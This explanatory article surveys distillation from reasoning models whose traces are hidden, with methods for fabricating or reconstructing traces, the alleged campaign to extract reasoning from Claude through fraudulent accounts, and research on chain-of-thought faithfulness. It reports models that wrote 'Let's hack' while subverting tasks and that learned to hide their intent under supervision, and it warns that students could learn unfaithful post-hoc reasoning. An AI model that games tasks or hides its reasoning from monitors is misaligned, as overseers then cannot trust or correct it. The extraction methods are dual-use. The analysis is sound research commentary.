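# Training student models on fabricated reasoning traces from teachers whose real reasoning is hidden

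## Warm starts, hidden reasoning and traces written afterwards

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. Given an algebra problem, it might set up an equation, try a substitution, find a sign error and start over before answering. Developers train models to work this way partly on examples, which often come from a stronger model. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and it is ordinary practice. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI offers its customers tools for it.

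Distillation gets harder when the provider hides the teacher's reasoning. Commercial reasoning models typically show an answer and at most a short summary of the steps behind it, so a developer who wants full traces to train on may have a model write them afterwards. These traces read like the reasoning that led to the answer, although the answer came first. A student trained on them might learn to solve problems, but it might also learn to write persuasive justifications for answers it reached in some other way. That would matter to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check on the model.

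### Learning from written reasoning

In supervised fine-tuning on traces, each training example has a question, a trace and an answer. The developer joins the trace and the answer into one target text and trains the student to predict it token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, write the quantity that training minimises as

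$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat{t},y)}\left[-\log p_S([\hat{t};y] \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $\hat{t}$ the trace, $y$ the answer and $p_S$ the probability that the student assigns to the text. At every position the student has the question and all of the target text so far, and the loss is larger the less probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Nothing in the formula depends on where the trace came from, or on whether its steps produced the answer. A trace that a model wrote while solving the problem and a trace that another model wrote to fit a known solution go in on equal terms. If they teach different things, the cause has to lie in the text.

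Reinforcement learning uses the student's own attempts. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, the model writes a group of 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, for instance for a correct final answer. The attempt's "advantage" is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four attempts earn a reward of 1 and twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one good reason to fine-tune on examples first. As CNAS explains, a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning can solve more of the problems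 it meets in reinforcement learning, and so it learns from harder ones. Fine-tuning on traces before reinforcement learning is a warm start. Confusingly, many papers call the same material "cold-start data".

Before R1, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. So a model can learn to reason without example traces, but R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore gave R1 a warm start. It collected thousands of example traces in a conversational style and fine-tuned its base model on them before reinforcement learning began.

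DeepSeek gave R1 a warm start partly for readability. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's original report of January 2025 says that it also wanted to see whether a small amount of good data would improve performance or speed up training, and that R1 did better than R1-Zero. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that the examples were meant to stabilize the early phase of reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that DeepSeek kept the set small to avoid fixing the model's reasoning style too firmly before it could develop its own through reinforcement learning. A warm start on fabricated traces would also set how the model writes when it begins to explore, and later training may or may not remove that style.

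*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's examples included reasoning from R1-Zero that human annotators had filtered and corrected, and that the exact composition of the set remains unknown.

### Why providers hide raw traces

A raw trace is the reasoning text that a model actually generated before answering. OpenAI hid raw traces from users when it released its first reasoning models, the o1 series, in September 2024. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for trouble. It also did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, meaning one not trained to follow its policies. The programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other developers from training on the reasoning, and was unhappy with the decision to hide it.

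That commercial motive has since become explicit. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that companies typically obscure full reasoning from users and that others work to extract it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says that its Claude models now summarize their internal reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. Zhang and colleagues mention another reason to hide traces, which is that they can repeat confidential instructions or private information from the model's context.

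Users see a summary with little detail in place of the raw trace. Zhang and colleagues studied the summaries from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, whose interface reports the number of hidden reasoning tokens for billing. Its non-empty summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens, and the hidden reasoning was typically about four times as long. In one example, the problem is to find the number $k$ for which $k\vec{a}+\vec{b}$ is parallel to $\vec{a}-3\vec{b}$. The summary gives a plan (compute two vectors, set up a proportion, solve) but no calculations, and it misstates the first step as computing "k as a + b". The visible answer has a short, correct derivation ending in $k=-\tfrac{1}{3}$. The provider withholds any other reasoning, including any false starts.

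Outsiders have nonetheless sometimes extracted hidden traces, as both Anthropic and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported in September 2026.

### The allegation against DeepSeek

The best-known alleged case of asking a teacher to write out its reasoning afterwards involves DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, the fewest of the three. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude "imagine and articulate the internal reasoning" that might have led to a "completed response", one step at a time. In effect, this produced large amounts of chain-of-thought text to train on.

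This account is Anthropic's, and the quoted words are its description of the prompts, which it did not publish. The figure of 150,000 covers the whole DeepSeek campaign, which Anthropic says also had Claude grade answers against rubrics and write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive queries. The number of exchanges that asked for imagined reasoning is not public. Anthropic also doesn't specify whose "completed response" Claude had to explain, so Claude may have been reconstructing its own hidden reasoning or inventing reasoning for another model's answer. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through request metadata, which outsiders cannot check.

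Babu reported for Reuters, in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Chinese government later responded to the wider American allegations. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who on 9 September called them groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique. The spokesperson was answering a US government advisory and spoke about distillation in general, without confirming or denying that anyone had asked Claude to imagine its reasoning.

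Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the company trained on this text. It is hard to think of another use for imagined reasoning in bulk, but that is weaker evidence than a training record. If DeepSeek did train on it, the model, the stage of training and the text's share of the data are all unknown, so this cannot count as a documented warm start on fabricated traces. In its September report, Anthropic does allege that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot used Claude's responses as training data, but those were responses to conversations that the three companies had replayed from their own users, not the imagined reasoning of February.

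The effect on any resulting model is even less clear. As CNAS points out, measuring it would require training the same baseline model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outside analysts have neither the model nor the data. The February allegation is useful, though one-sided, evidence of the practice itself, but evidence of its consequences has to come from experiments on open models.

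### Four kinds of training text

Discussions of distillation often use "reasoning traces" for several kinds of text, which differ in who wrote them and what information the writer had.

| Training text | Writer | What the writer works from |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The teacher, before it answers | The question and the steps so far |
| Reasoning summary | The provider's system, from the finished raw trace | The raw trace, which it compresses |
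| Teacher's later account | The teacher, after an answer exists | The question and the answer, usually without the raw trace |
| Third-model trace | A different model, after an answer exists | The question, the visible answer and perhaps the summary |

A teacher's later account and a third-model trace both become fabricated traces when a developer presents them to a student as the reasoning that led to the answer. The trace writer is the model that wrote the text. A trace is answer-conditioned if its writer was given the final answer, as most are, and answer-blind if the developer withheld it.

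A teacher's later account of its reasoning may be only slightly more reliable than another model's, even though the teacher produced the answer. A model that receives a finished answer in a new conversation, without its earlier trace, has to infer a route to that answer as any other reader would. It may well infer a route typical of itself, but that is still a guess about how it reached the answer that time.

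The vector problem shows what a third model can produce. From the question, the summary and the answer, the model that Zhang and colleagues built wrote a long trace that opens as if the solution were nowhere in sight. It says "Hmm", works out what parallel vectors have in common, and near the end stops with "Wait, let me check if there are other possibilities" before settling on −1/3. The value −1/3 had been part of its input from the start. The hesitation is a matter of style, copied from the traces on which the researchers had trained the writer. They are frank about this: a synthesized trace has to fit the visible question and answer and be useful for training, whether or not it matches the teacher's real reasoning. (How such writers work is the subject of the next section.)

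A fabricated trace can still be useful teaching material, because its steps can be valid even if it misrepresents how the teacher model found them. Pupils learn algebra from textbook solutions written by someone who already knew the answers. Those solutions leave out the search for a method, and a fabricated trace may also leave it out or describe one that never happened.

### Faithful reasoning and reasoning that a monitor can use

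Even a raw trace may misdescribe the process behind an answer. The model computes with large arrays of numbers and produces the trace as text along the way. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that models can rationalize biased answers without mentioning the bias. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that changing the written reasoning does not reliably change the answer, and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that advanced reasoning models often fail to mention hints that influenced them. Fabrication therefore adds a second gap, between the raw trace and the text the student trains on, to the existing one between the teacher's computation and its raw trace.

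Faithfulness is how well written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Sound reasoning can still be unfaithful if the model reached its answer another way. Nobody can yet fully read a large model's computation and compare it with the text, so researchers mostly rely on two narrower tests.

The test of causal dependence measures how much changing the written reasoning changes the answer. Suppose someone secretly crosses milk off a man's shopping list. If he comes home without milk, his shopping depended on the list. If he buys milk anyway, he was shopping from memory. Post-hoc reasoning is like the list in the second case, because it justifies an answer that is already fixed and does not determine it.

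Disclosure means that the written reasoning mentions the factors that influenced the answer. For example, suppose a manager hires a friend's son and writes a memo about his qualifications. Every sentence in the memo may be true, but it still fails on disclosure because it omits the friendship.

A trace can pass either test and fail the other. The shopper may follow his list exactly, but the list may not mention the advertisement that determined what he put on it. The manager may admit the friendship in a memo written a week after the decision, when editing the memo could no longer change the decision. A result on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other, and anyone who claims that fabricated traces make students "unfaithful" needs to specify which was measured.

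Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a specified behaviour from the trace. An accountant reading employees' expense notes may easily spot private dinners but have no chance of spotting inflated mileage, so the same notes are monitorable for one kind of cheating but not the other. The observer is often another model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehavior than watching its actions and outputs alone. In earlier work, OpenAI had found models that used the words "Let's hack" to announce their plan to subvert a task.

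The same research also warned that when developers apply strong supervision directly to the trace, models can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave. A warm start also trains on the trace directly, but it doesn't penalize incriminating thoughts, so the finding does not apply directly. Still, if the writer of the traces already knew the answer, the student trains on thousands of examples in which the reasoning wasn't needed to find it, and the student could learn to write its own reasoning the same way.

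## How a missing reasoning trace is written

### Prompting a model that already has the answer

The easiest way to write a missing trace is to give a model the question and the answer and ask for the reasoning in between. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how this differs from solving the problem. A model that solves a problem samples its trace $R$ from $P(R \mid Q)$, given only the question $Q$, while a model writing a missing trace samples from $P(R \mid Q, A)$ because it also sees the answer $A$.

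The prompts often ask the writer to act out solving the problem as well as explain the answer. One that Zhang and colleagues tested asks for doubts that the thinker resolves and approaches that the thinker explores and drops. The writer has no record of any dropped approaches, so it has to invent them. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, tell the writer to use the answer "privately" and to write as if meeting the problem for the first time and solving it live. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) starts from a real draft, a student's own wrong attempt, and asks the writer to repair it. Its prompt supplies the correct answer as a "checking hint" but forbids mentioning it in the result.

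Telling a model to hide the answer while it writes a trace can make it depend on the answer more. Peng and colleagues measured this dependence by how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the trace, but the dependence increased. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people who try not to think of something keep checking whether they are thinking of it.

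*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the idea. With no stronger teacher to copy, the researchers trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on its own reasoning about questions with known answers. The model saw about ten worked examples, then wrote a rationale and an answer for each question. The researchers kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process with the improved model. This loop stalls because questions the model keeps getting wrong never supply any training text.

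Their remedy was a step they called rationalization. For each question the model got wrong, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model again. One example asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. If the new rationale ended in the right answer, they added it to the training data without the hint, as though the model had come up with it unaided.

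On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On grade-school maths problems it raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Rationalized examples covered only 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA training questions and 0.5% of the maths ones. They supplemented reasoning that the model had produced without a hint, whereas the student of a hidden teacher may train on nothing but fabricated traces. The filter checked only the final answer, so it could not catch rationales that merely asserted that the question implied the answer, and the researchers found some of these among the model's outputs.

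Zelikman and colleagues suggested that $P(R \mid Q, A)$, the distribution of reasoning given both the question and the answer, may be a better place to search for good reasoning than $P(R \mid Q)$, where only the question is given. Peng and colleagues see a mismatch between the two distributions that can reduce accuracy, because the student must later reason without the answer.

### Trace Inversion

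Zhang and colleagues set out to show that hiding a model's reasoning does not stop others from copying its abilities. Prompting produced traces of only about 1,000 tokens, while R1's raw traces averaged about 6,100. They therefore trained a model specifically to write traces, a method they call Trace Inversion.

Training a writer requires raw traces, which a hidden teacher doesn't provide. The researchers got them from a surrogate, a second reasoning model whose traces are open. The surrogate was R1 in some experiments and, in others, a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by distilling R1. The researchers took the surrogate's traces for 10,000 questions from a public dataset and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, compress each trace into a summary. They prompted it to imitate the style of OpenAI's summaries, with bold headings and a first-person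 voice. The summaries of R1's traces had a median length of 537 tokens, close to the median of 592 for GPT-5.4 mini's own summaries.

They then fine-tuned a copy of the same Qwen model to reverse the compression. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x',y',b',t')}\left[-\log p_I(t' \mid x', y', b')\right]$$

where $x'$ is the question, $y'$ the surrogate's answer, $b'$ the summary, $t'$ the surrogate's raw trace and $p_I$ the probability that the writer assigns to that trace. The writer learns to expand a question, an answer and a summary into the trace that really went with them. A separate writer learns to do this without the summary, for teachers that show only answers.

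Next, the researchers asked the teacher 10,000 different questions and collected its answers and summaries, which cost $173 for GPT-5.4 mini. The trace writer then produced a trace for each question. Finally, they fine-tuned two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on the fabricated traces and the teacher's answers. The trace writer had also started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

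Every trace the writer is trained on led the surrogate to the answer paired with it, but in use the writer must produce a trace in the surrogate's style for an answer the surrogate might never have reached.

In the vector problem that GPT-5.4 mini solved, $\vec{a}=(1,2)$ and $\vec{b}=(-3,2)$, and $k\vec{a}+\vec{b}$ has to be parallel to $\vec{a}-3\vec{b}$.

| Stage | Reasoning summary | Visible answer | Fabricated trace |
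|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Lists two vectors to compute, one of them wrongly | $(k-3,\ 2k+2)$ and $(10,\ -4)$ | Asks what "same or opposite direction" means, then writes one vector as $\lambda$ times the other |
| Solving | Mentions a proportion | $-4(k-3)=10(2k+2)$, so $-24k=8$ | The paper omits this part |
| Checking | None | None | Wonders whether $\lambda$ could be positive, then looks for other solutions |
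| Result | None | $k=-\tfrac{1}{3}$ | $k=-\tfrac{1}{3}$ |

The visible answer already contains the whole calculation. Neither it nor the summary suggests that $\lambda$ could be positive or that there could be other solutions, so the writer invented both doubts. The second doubt is baseless, because $-24k=8$ has exactly one solution. A useful check would put $k=-\tfrac{1}{3}$ back into the problem, which gives $(-\tfrac{10}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3})$, or $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ times $(10,-4)$. Instead, the writer restates the definition of parallel vectors and declares the earlier result correct. Raw traces also contain idle checks like this, but here the result was never in doubt.

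Another of the paper's examples contains an error. A platoon has two soldiers left over when it splits into brigades of 7, and also when it splits into brigades of 12. The task is to find how many soldiers must join for it to divide evenly both ways. The answer, which the writer already had, is 82. Late in a mostly sound trace, the writer rechecks the result and writes "84 + (84 -2)=82", but the left side equals 166. A writer that already has the answer can therefore reach it through a false step, though one example doesn't show how often this happens, and R1 presumably makes slips too.

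### How closely the fabricated traces match

Zhang and colleagues could compare fabricated traces with raw ones only when the teacher was R1, since GPT-5.4 mini's are hidden. They used several measures of word overlap. Token-overlap F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the fabricated trace's tokens that also occur in the raw trace, with recall $R$, the share of the raw trace's tokens that the fabricated one covers:

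$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With summaries available, prompting alone scored 35.4 out of 100. A writer trained on the weak surrogate scored 52.8, and one trained on R1's own traces scored 64.4. (The paper's text gives 58.0 for this last figure, in conflict with its table.)

These numbers show that the trained writer sounds more like R1, but not that it recovered R1's reasoning. Any two traces about the same problem share numbers, symbols and stock phrases, and the weak surrogate had learned to reason from R1's outputs. The prompted traces were also about a sixth as long as R1's, which limited how much of R1's wording they could cover.

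Token overlap also ignores order, so a trace that adopts a method can score well against one that considers the same method and rejects it. The gap is narrower when overlap is measured by the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. On that measure, the weak-surrogate writer scores 24.8 and prompting scores 17.6. Even the writer trained on R1 reaches only 29.2. The paper gives no baseline for how much two separate attempts by R1 at the same problem overlap, which would help in interpreting these scores.

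One pair of traces shows the difference. The task is to prove that $x^2+y^2<1$ for positive numbers with $x^3+y^3=x-y$. In its raw trace, R1 considers a convexity argument, then the substitution $x=y+k$, and drops both. The fabricated trace sets $t=y/x$, reduces the claim to $t(2t^2-t+1)>0$ and finishes. The proof is good, but it leaves out R1's search.

Zhang and colleagues treat overlap as a secondary diagnostic and judge the traces by how well the students do.

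### What the students gained

The table gives accuracy in percent for the Qwen student with R1 as the teacher. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Training text | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Summaries and R1's answers | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
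| Fabricated traces, weak surrogate | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 |
| Fabricated traces, R1 as surrogate | 74.4 | 37.1 | 32.2 |
| R1's raw traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

On MATH500, the realistic version of the method, which uses a weak surrogate, barely improved the Qwen student's score. R1's raw traces added only one point, so there was little to gain. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimized the model for this benchmark. On JEEBench, which is more informative, the fabricated traces added 8 points, about half of what the raw traces added. The Llama student rose from 16.6% to 24.2% on JEEBench with fabricated traces, about the same as the 23.8% it reached with raw traces. On LiveCodeBench, the Llama student got worse with either kind of trace.

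The summaries helped. Without them, Qwen trained on the weak-surrogate writer's traces scored 66.4% on MATH500, below the untuned model, and 29.7% on JEEBench. If a provider also hid its summaries, this kind of copying would be less effective, at least for someone with only a weak surrogate.

When R1 served as both surrogate and teacher, training on the fabricated traces gave a higher MATH500 score (74.4%) than training on R1's raw traces (72.2%). The researchers think this is because the model that writes the traces can see the answer and leaves out the dead ends. The inequality proof is consistent with that explanation. However, the gap is only eleven problems out of 500, and training on the raw traces still gave a much higher score on JEEBench.

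### Later trace writers

Three later systems change how the writer learns or what input it receives: Final-Output Preference Learning (FOPL), from Shen and colleagues, and the systems in *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) and *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | How the writer learns | What it sees | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace Inversion | Imitates one surrogate's raw traces | Question, answer, sometimes a summary | Word overlap with R1; student accuracy |
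| FOPL | Learns to prefer raw traces to prompted ones, from four models | Question and answer | Resemblance to the right teacher; student accuracy |
| TraceForge | Imitates the student's own model family, then trains against a critic | Whole conversation, including tool use, and answer | Perceived authenticity; student accuracy, mainly on code |
| RECAST | No training, only prompts and a cleaning step | Question and answer | One complete run on one problem |

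FOPL uses prompted fabrications as examples of what to avoid. For each of 433 programming problems, Shen and colleagues collected raw traces and answers from four open models. They then prompted the same four models to write traces for each of those answers, which gave 6,928 pairs of one raw and one prompted trace. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(z^+)-g(z^-)\,]\big), \qquad g(z)=\log R_\theta(z\mid p)-\log R_0(z\mid p)$$

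where $p$ contains the question and answer, $z^+$ is the raw trace, $z^-$ the prompted one, $R_\theta$ the writer in training and $R_0$ the same writer before training. The quantity $g(z)$ measures how much more probable training has made the trace $z$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the writer becomes more inclined towards the raw trace relative to the prompted one. In effect, the writer learns to avoid whatever distinguishes a prompted fabrication from the real thing.

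Shen and colleagues tested whether such a writer picks up anything specific to the teacher. They had it write two traces for the same problem, one from the teacher's answer (Kimi's, for example) and one from another model's answer that reached the same result. A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then chose the one closer to the teacher's raw trace. It chose the trace written from the teacher's own answer between 57% and 65% of the time, depending on the teacher, where chance is 50%. The figure was 61% for MiMo, a model absent from the writer's training. A second judge chose the matching trace 55% to 58% of the time. A visible answer therefore carries a little information about its author's habits, but Shen and colleagues note that this does not demonstrate recovery of the hidden reasoning.

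FOPL's student was a small base model that scored 15.0% on MATH-500 before training. Training it on FOPL's traces, paired with DeepSeek's answers, raised its score to 33.2%, compared with 23.0% for DeepSeek's raw traces and 24.8% for the best prompted traces. Across four teachers and three mathematics and science benchmarks, FOPL beat the raw traces in 10 of 12 comparisons, each based on a single run.

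TraceForge is based on the idea that a student model learns more easily from reasoning in the style of its own model family. Wang trained a Qwen-family model to write reasoning traces, using 10,000 conversations from Qwen3.8-Max. A critic model was then trained to distinguish the writer's traces from real ones, while the writer was trained to produce traces that the critic would classify as real. The critic later picked the most convincing of four candidate traces. An outside judge rated how likely each trace was to be genuine, giving real Qwen traces an average of 0.66 and the critic's picks 0.82. The judge was probably rating how well a trace fit an expected style, since the fabricated traces scored higher than the real ones.

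For the student test, Wang took 5,000 examples from coding sessions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, kept the answers and replaced the reasoning. The student's score rose from 64.6% to 68.3% on HumanEval+ and from 52.4% to 59.5% on MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks. The HumanEval+ gain is six problems out of 164, and each condition had one training run. During training, the comparison student's HumanEval+ score fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and then recovered, so the final gap could easily depend on when training stopped.

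Another problem with the comparison is that the original text may only summarize Fable 5's reasoning. Wang describes this text, which comes from a public dataset, as the model's real reasoning. But Anthropic says its Claude models summarize their internal reasoning, and Wang writes in the introduction that the strongest models return at most a short summary. If the dataset contains summaries, TraceForge only beat summaries, as Trace Inversion had already done, and the result provides little evidence about raw traces.

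RECAST uses prompts to generate a reasoning trace and then cleans it. One model writes a first-person solution from the question and the answer, including why "I" chose one approach and abandoned another. If the trace is shorter than the teacher's answer, the system requests a longer one, which the developers acknowledge may encourage padding. A second model removes anything that reveals how the trace was made, such as mentions of templates or statements of the answer that come too early. The developers ran the full pipeline on one MATH-500 problem, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the teacher, and report no results for student models. They call the traces "auditable", meaning well organized and self-contained. They also say that a trace is a proxy for the hidden reasoning and may be a post-hoc rationalization.

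Rival researchers have rerun Trace Inversion with very different results. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026), whose own method asks the teacher to expand each step of a brief solution in a separate query, reports good results. With answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Trace Inversion raised a Qwen student from 70.9% to 75.4% on MATH-500, while training on the teacher's explanations of its answers gave 72.1%. In Shen and colleagues' rerun, Trace Inversion gave only 17.0% on MATH-500. The untuned student scored 15.0%, and the weakest prompted traces they report for the same teacher gave 18.4%. In Wang's rerun, the student fell to just 3.7% on HumanEval+.

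The reruns differ from the original in ways that could affect the results. Shen and colleagues used a different model to write the traces and gave it no summaries, and Wang applied the method to long coding conversations. Wang says the resulting traces had a generic voice and often restated the answer. The traces Zhang and colleagues print instead ramble in the first person, so Wang's version may not have reproduced the method. All three reruns come from developers of competing methods. Their results suggest that a trace writer's success with one task and student does not reliably predict its success with another.

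### Whose reasoning the student copies

A Trace Inversion student learns from text with several sources. In the vector problem, the calculation comes from GPT-5.4 mini's visible answer, and the writing style comes from the surrogate. Anything else comes from the Qwen model that became the trace writer.

One way to estimate how much the hidden teacher contributes is to train the student on the surrogate's own traces, which anyone who can train a trace-writing model already has. The paper's headline comparison uses a weaker baseline, training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. Llama scored 16.4% on MATH500 with that baseline and 52.4% with fabricated traces for the same model, but it scored 42.1% before any fine-tuning. Most of the gap therefore comes from the baseline lowering Llama's score. The table compares training on the surrogate's own traces (first number) with training on fabricated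 traces for GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries (second number).

| Surrogate | Student | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Qwen | 72.2 → 76.0 | 43.7 → 43.7 | 33.2 → 28.9 |
| R1 | Llama | 59.6 → 52.4 | 23.8 → 19.9 | 9.8 → 10.0 |
| Weak surrogate | Qwen | 63.2 → 73.2 | 19.7 → 31.6 | 22.9 → 25.6 |
| Weak surrogate | Llama | 48.8 → 48.3 | 11.3 → 16.8 | 9.1 → 10.2 |

With R1 as the surrogate, the hidden teacher gave no consistent improvement. Zhang and colleagues note that R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these benchmarks, and they expect larger gains when the teacher is much stronger than the best available surrogate.

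With the weak surrogate, fabricated traces won five of the six comparisons, two of them by ten points or more. The student may have learned from correct solutions rather than from GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. The weak surrogate solves 32.6% of JEEBench and GPT-5.4 mini solves 85.1%, so the surrogate's own traces presumably contain many more wrong solutions. One way to test this, which Zhang and colleagues do not report, is to give the same writer correct answers from a textbook, much as STaR used the answers in its datasets. If the student did equally well, the hidden teacher's main contribution would have been correct answers.

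FOPL's results also suggest that a developer would have gained nothing by choosing a closed teacher over an open one. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, whose reasoning is hidden, as the teacher, FOPL's student scored 29.8% on MATH-500, compared with 23.4% when trained on Luna's answers alone. But the same method had reached 33.2% with answers from DeepSeek's open model.

TraceForge gives the teacher's answers a larger role. A student trained on fabricated traces and Fable 5's answers scored 68.3% on HumanEval+. Training on Qwen3.8-Max's own reasoning and answers gave only 47.0%, even though their style was native to the student's model family. In coding sessions the answer includes the code, so it carries much more of the teacher's work than an answer like "−1/3" does. Wang also replaced Fable 5's answers in the training targets with new ones that Qwen3.8-Max wrote to follow the fabricated traces.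 Wang reports that the student did about as well, but gives no figures. If the result holds, the fabricated traces already contained the useful content of the teacher's answers.

The student may also have been capable of some of the reasoning before distillation. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave distilled models new problems and calculated how probable each sentence of their output was under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. Sentences that were clearly more probable under the teacher than under the original student were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans. Many others were about equally probable under both, and distillation had only made them more likely. These students had learned from visible traces. Outsiders can't run the same test with a hidden teacher because they can't get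 its probabilities for each sentence, but they could use the surrogate and the trace writer in its place.

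## What in a trace teaches the student

The Trace Inversion student gained eight points on JEEBench from traces that another model had written afterwards. This gain does not by itself show that the other model recovered the teacher's reasoning, because a trace can help a student in other ways. It contains words and facts that connect the question to the answer. It gives the student more tokens, and so more computation, before it answers. It also shows the student the form and length its output should have. To separate these effects, researchers damage the traces, keep the answers correct and measure how much of the gain remains.

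### Explanations placed after the answer

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small students (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. All three are far weaker than current models. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, saw each question together with the correct choice and wrote a short rationale for it, so every rationale in the study was answer-conditioned. The rationale came before the answer in some training sets, as in ordinary chain-of-thought training, and after it in others.

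A student trained to give the answer first also does so when tested, so anything it writes afterward can't improve the answer. These students still did better than those that reasoned first, with all three models and on all three datasets. The table gives each student's accuracy in percent, averaged over the datasets.

| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.8 | 67.1 | 66.7 |
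| Rationale, then answer | 67.7 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.7 | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 36.4 | 34.5 | 27.2 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 70.1 | 74.2 | 71.6 |

Training on text that follows the answer can still improve the answer, because the student adjusts the same weights to predict the rationale as it uses to read the question. For example, one question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster. A student that learns to predict the word "strength" after answering has presumably connected the question with the relevant fact, and it can use that connection without writing the word. This would also explain why shuffling the words of a rationale placed after the answer lowered scores by less than three points in every case.

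Training on a few well-chosen words from the rationale, in any order, worked as well as training on the whole rationale. Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients to estimate how much each token of the rationale contributed to the answer, then trained on only the most important ones, placed after the answer. GPT-2 scored 71.3% on CommonsenseQA this way, compared with 70.9% for full rationales. Tokens picked with Word2Vec, an older method based on similarity of meaning, gave 63.8%, hardly better than the 63.1% from answers alone.

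Extra computation explains part of the benefit of reasoning before answering. When meaningless placeholder tokens replaced the rationale, GPT-2's accuracy rose with the number of tokens up to about eleven, then levelled off and fell. It never matched the accuracy of a student trained on real rationales.

Training students on shuffled rationales placed before the answer did much more harm than leaving the rationale out. On QuaRel, where each question has two options, the three students scored between 21% and 45%, although guessing would give 50%. They can't have been answering every question and just choosing badly. Students trained on heavily masked rationales often wrote mask tokens until they ran out of space, and those trained on shuffled text may have failed to reach an answer in a similar way. A low score can therefore come from unfinished responses rather than from not knowing the answer.

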